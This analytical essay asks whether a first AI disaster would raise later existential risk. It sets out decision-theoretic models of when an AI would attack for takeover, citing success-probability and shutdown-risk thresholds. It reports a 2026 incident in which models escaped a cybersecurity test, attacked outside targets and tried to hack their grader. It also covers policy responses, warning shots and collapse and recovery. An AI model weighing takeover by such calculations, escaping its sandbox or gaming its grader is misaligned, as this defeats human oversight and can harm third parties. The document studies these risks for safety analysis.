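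The online essay *Defect or Cooperate* considers how rivals would affect Clippy, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. If Clippy cooperates, it ends up with a tenth of everything, unless another AI takes over, in which case it gets nothing. It therefore cooperates only if the chance that no rival takes over is at least ten times its own chance of succeeding. If there is a 90% chance that no rival takes over, Clippy needs a chance above 9% to try to take over itself. If there is only a 30% chance, it needs a chance above 3%. This treats Clippy's own chance as fixed, but rivals could lower it, especially if some of them sided with humanity and helped defend it.

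The risk of shutdown matters more for an AI that plans far ahead. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) models the choice between cooperation and confrontation as a Markov decision process, in which each decision affects the situation the AI faces next and shutdown is possible. A 5% chance of shutdown each year adds up to about 64% over twenty years, so cooperation could look like a poor choice to an AI with long-term goals, even if humans treat it fairly tolerantly.

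Shulman drew a reassuring conclusion from the same reasoning. An AI that might defeat humanity but is far from sure of it has less reason to fight than a nearly invincible one, because it would risk losing whatever cooperation offers. People could make cooperation more attractive by building AIs whose wants take few resources to satisfy, or by credibly promising to treat cooperative AIs well. If cooperation is worth 95 to an AI instead of 60, it needs a 95% chance of success before it attacks. But a promise is credible only if whoever makes it will be around to keep it, so a government that may fall within the year can't offer much. This is another way turbulence could lower the chance of success at which an AI would attack.

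Stricter control can give an AI more reason to attack while making an attack less likely to succeed. Suppose new rules after a disaster raise the chance of shutdown from 10% to 50%, so the threshold for attacking in the first example falls from 54% to 30%. If the same rules cut the AI's chance of a successful attack from 60% to 5%, it would no longer attack. If they cut it only to 40%, it would still attack, so rules that raise the risk of shutdown give little protection unless they also substantially limit what the AI can do.

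It is uncertain how well any of this describes real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked outside targets. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked systems unrelated to their task, tried to hack the "grader" scoring them, and sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. Those agents don't look much like a single AI weighing its own survival, though the inequality might still apply to the swarm as a whole. Sotala also warns that a very capable AI could still be irrational in some respects, so it might attack with no real chance of success or miss a good opportunity.

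### A disaster as a warning

The main objection to step 3 is that people would learn from the first disaster. Writers on AI call an incident a "warning shot" if it reveals a danger while there is still time to act. Ten million deaths would be a very strong warning, and governments might respond with controls they could not have passed before.

The history of nuclear power offers some support for this. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the US nuclear industry set up an institute by the end of that year to inspect plants and share lessons. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments adopted a convention requiring early notification of nuclear accidents, which the Soviet Union signed despite the Cold War.

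The accident at Three Mile Island followed a similar incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the same kind of valve stuck open in September 1977 and the operators closed off the leak in time. Engineers at the company that had designed both reactors saw that operators elsewhere might misread the fault and turn off the emergency cooling. No clear warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island, and they misread the fault and turned off the cooling.

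Aviation has one of the best safety records of any industry, but it too has missed a warning. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, after faulty sensor data led automated software to push the nose down repeatedly. The US regulator had airlines remind pilots how to respond, and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In March 2019 the same software contributed to a second crash, in Ethiopia, which killed 157. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft only after that second crash, and the US grounding lasted 20 months.

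In both industries, experts knew about the problem before the accident that brought reform. That weakens the case for relying on small warnings, but it is less relevant to a disaster with ten million deaths, which nobody could overlook. The greater problem with a warning that large is that the people who would have to act on it might be dead, out of office or busy feeding survivors. Three Mile Island killed nobody directly and left every US institution intact, so they could all concentrate on the lesson. A warning is most useful when it is large enough to force action but still leaves governments able to act.

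The OpenAI incident was close to the small end of that range. The models were supposed to be exploiting vulnerable test software when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face told the police about the attack before it knew whose models were responsible. Booth says the breach was serious but had limited immediate consequences, and that the same behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have had much worse ones.

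*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports a quick response, with inquiries opened by early November by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and several individual states. Amodei cited the incident as one of two reasons for slowing AI development, along with AI's growing ability to build its own successors. Amodei argued that a more capable swarm that behaved no better could have done catastrophic damage, and that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, at a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

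A warning helps only if people learn the right lesson from it. Nguyen and colleagues object that calling the agents "rogue" directs attention to the model's behaviour and away from the managers who decided how to build and test it. If investigators accepted the "rogue" account, a company might retrain the model without fixing the flawed test environment. After a much larger disaster, a company close to ruin and a government facing an election would have even stronger reasons to prefer a convenient explanation.

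### An illustrative calculation

Turbulence and reform pull in opposite directions, and a simple calculation shows how they combine. The figures are purely illustrative. Suppose the risk of an existential catastrophe from a later AI project is 2% if there is no earlier disaster, 4% if a disaster brings turbulence, and 1% if it brings reform. If t is the probability that the disaster brings turbulence, and reform is the only alternative, the later risk in percent is

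4 × t + 1 × (1 − t) = 1 + 3t.

This is greater than 2 only if t is greater than one-third. At t = 50%, the later risk is 2.5%, so the disaster has added half a percentage point. At t = 20%, the later risk is 1.6%, so the disaster, despite killing ten million people, has slightly reduced the risk of extinction or permanent ruin.

These figures are conditional on the first disaster happening. If that disaster has a 5% chance, the extra half a percentage point at t = 50% adds only 0.025 percentage points to total risk today, or 1 in 4,000.

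The break-even value of t depends heavily on the other assumptions. It equals (2 − r)/(T − r), where T is the risk after turbulence and r is the risk after reform, both in percent.

| Risk after turbulence | Risk after reform | Turbulence must be more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 50% |
| 4% | 1% | 33% |
| 10% | 1% | 11% |
| 4% | 1.8% | 9% |

In the last row, reform is mostly symbolic and cuts the risk only from 2% to 1.8%. A disaster would then raise existential risk unless turbulence was very unlikely. The outcome therefore depends on how much the reforms achieve as well as how likely they are.

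A disaster might also change little, much as COVID-19 left many international institutions roughly as they were. If t is the probability of turbulence, R is the probability of reform, and the risk stays at 2% when neither follows, the later risk is (2 + 2t − R)%. The disaster then raises existential risk whenever turbulence is more than half as likely as reform. For example, with a 20% chance of turbulence, a 30% chance of reform and a 50% chance of no real change, the later risk is 2.1%, so the disaster raises the risk even though reform is more likely than turbulence.

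Real countries could have both, for example strict AI laws at home and a collapsed agreement abroad. Timing matters as well. Funke and colleagues found that most political effects of financial crises faded within ten years. If the dangerous AI project came thirty years after the disaster, the turbulence might be over, but governments might also have repealed the reforms. If it came after two years, the disorder might still be at its worst, and new laws might not yet be in force.

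### Coordination in late 2026

Arrangements made before a disaster affect all of these numbers. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team verify that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor assess it, and have an independent board committee oversee everyone involved. Under the accord, companies should also ensure that their models don't hack systems in unintended ways, a concern that followed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

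The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Voluntary promises seem especially vulnerable to turbulence. A company falls behind if it keeps them and its rivals don't, and no court can make the rivals comply. The auditors could still be valuable after a disaster, because investigators would have records to examine and people to consult who already knew the systems.

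Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also asks for legislation. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a controlled pace of development overall. Having a proposal like this ready makes useful reform more likely, since legislators in a crisis could adopt it instead of starting from nothing.

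Anthropic has independently delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh's (2026) newsletter post *AI*. The difference suggests how long a company thinks it can wait without a rule that binds its competitors.

Amodei's "race to the top" strategy is to show that careful practices are possible and let competition for staff and customers push other companies to copy them. He says the strategy works best for a company at the front of the field, and admits that being there also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore also draws others into a race to superintelligence, which is a poor trade if even the best current practices are inadequate.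 Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to self-regulation itself, noting that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both welcomed Amodei's first essay, but that all three men run companies competing for market share and investors' money.

After a catastrophe, job candidates and customers might care much more about AI safety, which would strengthen the race to the top among developers. Or they might have more urgent worries, and a developer short of money might drop its most expensive precautions first.

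Relations with China matter even more. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. If a disaster convinced each government that the other would keep building AI anyway, the same reasoning could keep both of them racing. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that an international deal is probably necessary, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and the US lead is far shorter than that. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate.

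If Lifland is right, national reform alone would not reduce the later risk very far, and reaching the 1% in the calculation would require cooperation between the United States and China. A disaster could make that cooperation easier or harder, depending on whom they blamed. The White House has taken steps to establish an incident-reporting hotline with China, which would offer modest protection. If an American AI system accidentally attacked Chinese hospitals, a call within the first hour might keep China from mistaking it for an act of war.

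The 2026 evidence therefore supports a fair chance of reform, but a much smaller chance of reform that binds every important developer. It is encouraging that governments and companies responded within months to an incident that hurt nobody. But most of what they agreed to depends on continued goodwill, which turbulence would strain.

### Why the second failure should be existential

Even if turbulence makes another AI failure more likely, that failure could be one more disaster from which humanity recovers. The later existential risk is the product of two probabilities:

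P(serious AI failure) × P(the failure is existential, given that it happens).

The 2% in the calculation could come from a 20% chance of a serious failure and a 10% chance that such a failure would be existential. Suppose racing and weak inspections double the chance of a serious failure to 40%, but people can contain all the extra failures. The existential share then falls to 5%, and the existential risk is still 2%. Step 3 would be partly true, since failures would be more common, but step 4 would not follow.

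Reaching 4% would require turbulence to cause more permanent failures. Damaged defences could do this, because the capabilities an AI needs for a decisive strategic advantage depend on how strong everyone else is. An AI too weak to dominate a world with working armies, security services and well-run rival AI systems might be able to do so after they had broken down. Emergency decisions could also make permanent failures more likely. A government that had put an AI system in charge of food, electricity and policing during the recovery would already have given it much of what it needed to rule and to prevent people from ever recovering.

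However, a disaster could also destroy resources that a later AI needs. Sotala notes that an AI may depend on the human economy for electricity and other resources, so an attack that wrecks the economy endangers the AI itself. If the first disaster had already destroyed power stations and factories, a later AI would find it harder to survive without people, let alone dominate them. Greater automation weakens this protection. Step 4 is therefore most plausible after a disaster that kills people but leaves machines intact, as a pandemic would, and in an economy that needs few human workers.

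AI will probably be more capable by the time of a second failure, which makes an existential outcome more likely. But AI would have become more capable even without the first disaster, so most of that increase is part of the 2% baseline rather than escalation.

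## How mass death or accumulated damage could end in permanent loss

An AI disaster could lead to permanent loss even if no later AI project failed. Survivors might be less able to withstand a natural pandemic or a nuclear war, or they might rebuild a society that never regains what the old one had. Some researchers think many smaller AI harms could add up to a collapse or a lasting loss of human control, without any single event killing ten million people.

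### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the path to extinction into three stages and describe a layer of defence at each. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response stops it from becoming global. Resilience lets some people survive a global catastrophe and rebuild. The probability that a particular danger causes extinction is

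p = c × g × e.

Here c is the probability that prevention fails, g is the probability that response then fails, and e is the probability that resilience then fails too.

Because the three numbers multiply, a shock that weakens two layers raises the risk by more than the two kinds of damage would separately. With invented values of 10% for c, 20% for g and 5% for e, the risk of extinction from a new pandemic, which could be entirely natural, is 0.1%. Suppose an earlier AI disaster killed medical staff and emptied food stores. If the loss of staff alone doubles g to 40%, the risk rises to 0.2%. If the loss of food alone triples e to 15%, the risk rises to 0.3%. If both happen, the risk is 10% × 40% × 15%, or 0.6%, six times the original.

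The disaster might also lead governments to supervise laboratories more strictly. If that halved c, the risk would still be 0.3%, three times its original level. Preventive reforms would have to cut c to a sixth of its old value to offset the damage to the other two layers.

A shock can do much harm only to a layer that currently works. If a large asteroid hit the Earth, people could do almost nothing to keep the damage from becoming global, so g is already close to 100% and losing response capacity would hardly matter. The danger grows most for threats that people now usually contain, such as epidemics.

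Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out interactions between the layers. Travel restrictions in a pandemic, for example, might slow the disease but also delay research on a treatment. They do discuss how one disaster can disable the defences against another, using the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, the 1977 collision of two airliners at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted planes to Tenerife, where they filled the taxiways. Pilots therefore had to taxi along the runway, which removed the usual separation between taxiing planes and those taking off.

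### Great-power war as a risk factor

A risk factor can weaken several layers at once. Ord's main example in *The Precipice* is war between great powers. He estimates existential risk over the next century at about one in six, and guesses that about a tenth of it would disappear if people knew the great powers would not fight each other. On those figures, the possibility of such a war accounts for about 1.7 percentage points of existential risk.

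Most of that risk can't come from nuclear weapons directly, because Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at only about one in a thousand. The rest has to come from other things hostile countries do. They develop new weapons, which makes prevention harder, and stop sharing information about common dangers, which weakens the response. Fighting can also destroy the food stores and power stations that survivors would need. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that even a regional war could hinder worldwide cooperation.

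Ord's tenth is a guess, and part of it overlaps with the escalation argument. AI is the largest item in Ord's total, so some of the risk from great-power war comes from countries that race to build AI and lose control of it. If we added the full 1.7 points to an estimate of escalation, we would count that risk twice. The rest still matters, because an AI disaster that one power blamed on another could help start a war whose worst consequences had nothing to do with AI.

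### A collapse that sets off a second danger

Some dangers stay under control only while people keep working to control them. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) examines stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the Earth by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles fall out within about five years, so somebody has to keep replacing them. In computer simulations, stopping the injections while greenhouse gas levels are high brings on the postponed warming at about 2 °C per decade, ten times the rate when the paper was written.

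Governments would have a strong reason never to stop geoengineering, so Baum and colleagues think an interruption is unlikely unless society collapses first. They imagine a pandemic that kills a large part of humanity and ends trade between regions. Survivors in farming areas could probably feed themselves by manual labour, as people did for most of history. But if geoengineering also stopped and the climate warmed rapidly, they might not know which crops to plant from one year to the next, and the climate scientists who could have told them would be gone. Even those who guessed correctly might not have the right seeds. Baum and colleagues can't rule out human extinction, but they also think survivors might adapt and build a stronger civilization.

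The first disaster would probably have to be enormous. If a single small country ran the programme, a local collapse could stop it, but other countries could take over and phase it out slowly. If a broad coalition ran it, a disaster would have to disable every member able to continue it alone. Baum and colleagues judge that neither the Second World War nor the combination of the First World War and the 1918 flu would have been large enough, because the United States and other industrial countries kept their technological capacity. An AI disaster that only just passed ten million deaths would fall far short. *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* reports that researchers still disagree about how serious and how manageable the sudden warming would be.

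### How a collapse outgrows the shock that caused it

*Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (Hanson, 2007), an economist's chapter in Bostrom and Ćirković's 2008 collection, gives a more general reason to worry about what follows a disaster. It defines social collapse as a fall in productivity out of proportion to the disruption that caused it. Modern production depends on many specialized systems, such as electricity, water, transport and medicine, and a long failure of any one can stop the others.

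Cooperation can also break down. People normally keep their promises partly because they will need each other's trust later. In a severe crisis, the immediate gain from cheating may matter more. A judge whose life is in danger might take a bribe. Thieves then expect to go unpunished, and other people stop investing in anything that could be stolen. Leaders who fear this breakdown have a reason to understate the crisis, but the public knows that and stops believing them.

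How likely such a collapse is to kill everyone depends on how much people differ in their ability to survive. If only the strength of the disaster mattered, Hanson's extrapolation from past wars would give a chance of roughly one in a thousand each year that a war wiped out humanity. Hanson then tries a different assumption, that people differ greatly. Let S be the number of deaths a disaster would cause in an unlimited population, T the actual population and D the actual deaths. Then

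1/D = 1/S + 1/T.

When S equals T, half of humanity survives. To leave only 100 people out of 8.3 billion, S would have to be about 83 million times the population. On this assumption, the yearly chance of fewer than 100 survivors is about one in 500,000. Both figures come from extending a curve far beyond any war that has happened, so the gap between them is more useful than either figure. That gap is a good argument for shelters and remote communities, which make survival more varied.

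### Whether survivors could rebuild

Hanson assumed that 100 people living close together would be enough to continue the species, and that their descendants could return to today's level of population and productivity within 20,000 years. Few people have studied in detail whether so few survivors could recover. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* attributes this partly to governments having little incentive to plan for a future in which their country probably no longer exists.

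In a 2020 analysis, Luisa Rodriguez considered three disasters. In the mildest, half of humanity dies but buildings, roads and the climate are unharmed. In the second, 90% die and survivors face badly damaged infrastructure and something like a nuclear winter. In the third, 99.99% die, leaving about 800,000 people. Rodriguez rated extinction within about a generation as "exceedingly unlikely" in the first case, "very unlikely" in the second and "fairly unlikely" in the third. She put the point at which extinction becomes more likely than survival somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

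Food and other goods left behind would give survivors time to learn how to farm or fish. Rodriguez expects this period to last between one and ten years in the mildest case. Between one and two billion people are already subsistence farmers. But learning in time would not be easy. More than a hundred men on the Franklin expedition, fit and well supplied, died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did.

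The other main reason is that survivors would live in many separate groups. Suppose that eight million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is

0.99^800,

or about one in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, it would be 45%. Independence does most of the work here, as Rodriguez recognizes. If there were a 5% chance that one problem would destroy every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 5% however many groups there were. The rapid warming that Baum and colleagues describe is just such a problem, since it would affect harvests everywhere at once.

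Even if some people survived a catastrophe, humanity would lose most of its potential if they could never rebuild an advanced society. William MacAskill discusses this possibility in a chapter of *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which the video series A Happier World summarizes. If 99% of people died, the remaining 80 million would be about as many as were alive in 2500 BC, but they would have tools, buildings, written knowledge and probably some engineers. According to the summary, they would probably industrialize again, though it could take centuries to return to today's level of development.

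A Happier World uses Hiroshima as an example of recovery. The atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people and damaged 90% of the city's buildings, yet a limited rail service was running within days and the population recovered within ten years. But Hiroshima could get help from the rest of Japan and from abroad, whereas after a worldwide collapse there might be no undamaged place to send it.

The summary of MacAskill's chapter warns that people are using up the most accessible coal, and that survivors would find it extremely hard to industrialize without it. But Hanson thinks depletion would probably matter little, because growth rates don't seem to depend much on natural resources. MacAskill's worry seems better founded for the early stages of industry. A country without coal can buy it from one that has some, so comparing the growth of different countries doesn't show what would happen if nobody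 could get any.

Haydn Belfield, who has written a book chapter on recovery, commented on the A Happier World summary that extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely, though nobody can rule out either. Belfield thinks the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world.

### A recovery that leads somewhere worse

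Nick Beckstead had raised a similar concern in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015). He considered disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people and thought a full recovery significantly more likely than not. But the scientific and social progress of the last few centuries has no historical parallel, and experts don't agree on what caused it. The historian David Christian told Beckstead that some form of industrialization was almost inevitable once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge between generations. The economic historian Joel Mokyr credited an unusual scientific culture in Europe and thought nobody would have developed antibiotics or digital computers without it. If Mokyr is right, a disaster that destroyed scientific culture could end progress even if the factories survived.

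A long stall in progress would be dangerous because humanity would spend more time exposed to other threats. If the risk of extinction were 0.01% a year, a delay of fifty years would add about half a percentage point to the total risk, and a delay of a thousand years would add more than nine points. But a stall might lower the yearly risk by postponing dangerous inventions. Beckstead replies that people can spread and use existing weapons even if nobody invents new ones.

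Worse values could do permanent damage without any further deaths. If a disaster hit open societies hardest, an authoritarian government might come to dominate the world and later use advanced technology to make its power permanent. Or a culture opposed to openness and equality might spread so widely that nothing remained to challenge it.

Beckstead concludes that, for most dangers, disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people contribute roughly as much to existential risk as events that would kill everyone directly. In a hypothetical case where the smaller disasters are twenty times as likely as the larger ones, the two contribute equally if 5% of the smaller disasters lead to permanent loss. Beckstead says AI may be an exception, because direct extinction might be about as likely as a smaller catastrophe.

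There is less hope that lessons from the first disaster would protect humanity against any of these routes than against a second AI failure. Beckstead expects such lessons to be narrow. People still prepare for pandemics partly because of the 1918 flu, but it did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. Likewise, an AI disaster might lead to excellent rules for AI but leave the world less able to deal with other threats.

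### Many smaller AI harms

A collapse might not need a large first disaster. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two hypotheses. Under the "decisive" hypothesis, an abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligence, destroys humanity or its prospects. Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

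Kasirzadeh illustrates the second hypothesis with a scenario called "the perfect storm MISTER", which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization and rights infringement. By 2040, when the scenario is set, fake images and propaganda have made reasonable public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and rival blocs led by the United States and China have split the world economy. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust official information riot, and governments overwhelmed by their own crises can't coordinate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

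The hypothesis requires AI to do damage faster than people repair it. Suppose a society can withstand a shock of 100 units, and each year AI harms reduce that capacity by five units while repairs restore three. After twenty years, it can withstand only 60, so a shock of 70 that it once would have survived would now make it collapse. If repairs restored all five units each year, the damage would not accumulate.

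Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any past civilization, and that COVID-19 spread from one region to disrupt economies everywhere. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to be global, but it doesn't explain why the collapse would be permanent. COVID-19 reached almost every country, and most economies were growing again within a year or two. The survivors of Kasirzadeh's wars would presumably have the same advantages as the survivors in Rodriguez's cases, so the scenario needs another reason why they couldn't rebuild. A weaker version, in which accumulated harm leads to a recoverable catastrophe, is much easier to defend.

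Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could slowly lose their influence over the economy, culture and government through ordinary incentives, without a collapse, a sudden jump in AI capabilities or openly hostile AI. Institutions serve people partly because companies need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Each decision to replace people with AI might make sense by itself, but people would gradually lose their leverage over institutions.

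Chin treats accumulative risk and gradual loss of control as one category, though they differ in ways that affect how to address them. Chin also describes a scenario in which AI displaces so many workers that people can't afford basic necessities.

| Route | How it begins | What completes it | Why the loss might last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation (Sotala) | One AI disaster with ten million deaths | A later AI failure | A hostile AI could prevent recovery |
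| Accumulative collapse (Kasirzadeh) | Many smaller AI harms | A shock that society could once have survived | Connected systems fail together and nobody can restart them |
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Institutions replace people with AI | No single event | People no longer have the power to change institutions |

Gradual disempowerment best explains why the loss would be permanent, since the process leaves the people who could reverse it unable to do so. Disempowerment could also happen in a calm and prosperous world. Making institutions more resilient would help against the collapse Kasirzadeh describes, but it might make disempowerment worse if those institutions had stopped serving people.

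*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that both accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. This seems a bigger problem for accumulative collapse, because mass unemployment, divided markets and attacks on power grids would also hurt the companies that build AI. That might slow the harm before society became fragile enough to break. Disempowerment would disrupt progress less, because AI companies could prosper throughout. But for years people would still have votes and jobs and could object.

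### What past survival can show

Humanity has recovered from every disaster so far, which is some evidence that it would recover from another. Suppose that 15 past disasters each killed more than ten million people and that none caused a permanent collapse. If q is the chance that such a disaster causes one, and the disasters are independent and comparable, the chance of getting through all 15 is

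(1 − q)^15.

If each disaster had an 18% chance of causing a permanent collapse, humanity would have had only about a 5% chance of getting through 15 disasters without one. A higher risk per disaster would make that record even less likely, so statisticians would call 18% the 95% upper bound. The true risk could be far lower, or even zero, but 15 disasters are too few to show that it is low. Bringing the upper bound down to 1% would take about 300 disasters without a permanent collapse.

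The bound also depends on how historians divide the past into separate disasters. It would be 35% with seven disasters and about 10% with thirty. The disasters were also not fully independent, since the First World War helped spread the 1918 flu and contributed to the Second World War. Counting those three as one event would leave 13 disasters and raise the bound to 21%.

Survivorship is a deeper problem. Suppose 100 worlds each go through 15 disasters, and a permanent collapse leaves nobody to write history. About five worlds survive if q, the chance that a disaster causes permanent collapse, is 18%, and about 86 survive if it is 1%. Historians in every surviving world have the same record of 15 disasters and no permanent collapse, so they can't infer q from the record alone. Philosophers disagree about whether the historians may also treat their own existence as evidence. If they may, their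 existence favours the lower q, because about 17 times as many worlds survive. The problem is smaller for outcomes that leave historians alive, such as a permanent tyranny, because people could see that one had happened.

Past disasters may also not be comparable with future ones. Apart from the Black Death, none of the disasters Beckstead lists killed more than about 5% of humanity. Estimates of the Black Death's toll range from about 10% to 45% of the world's population, but it struck in the fourteenth century, before the rapid progress that a modern disaster might interrupt. One reader of Beckstead's article pointed out that the plague helped surviving peasants in western Europe by raising their wages. Beckstead replied that we can still learn little from it about what a similar death toll would do today.

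New technology could make recovery easier or harder. Vaccines and modern farming help people survive shocks that would once have killed them, but a city that needs electricity for its water is more vulnerable to a blackout than a medieval village. David Manheim suggests that growing complexity may make societies more fragile, perhaps inevitably. The "fragile world hypothesis", as quoted in the EA Forum's *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises*, holds that if technology develops indefinitely, a shock big enough for complete collapse becomes almost certain. This is only a hypothesis, but if fragility is rising, judging today's risk by past disasters would underestimate it.

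Past disasters may also have consequences that haven't happened yet. The Second World War led to nuclear weapons, and if those weapons ever destroyed civilization, the war would look like an early step towards permanent loss.

An AI disaster that killed just over ten million people would probably have far less than an 18% chance of causing a permanent collapse. COVID-19 killed about twice as many people, and farms, power stations and governments kept working almost everywhere. The 18% bound doesn't apply to an engineered pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people in an economy that depended on AI, because history has no comparable case.
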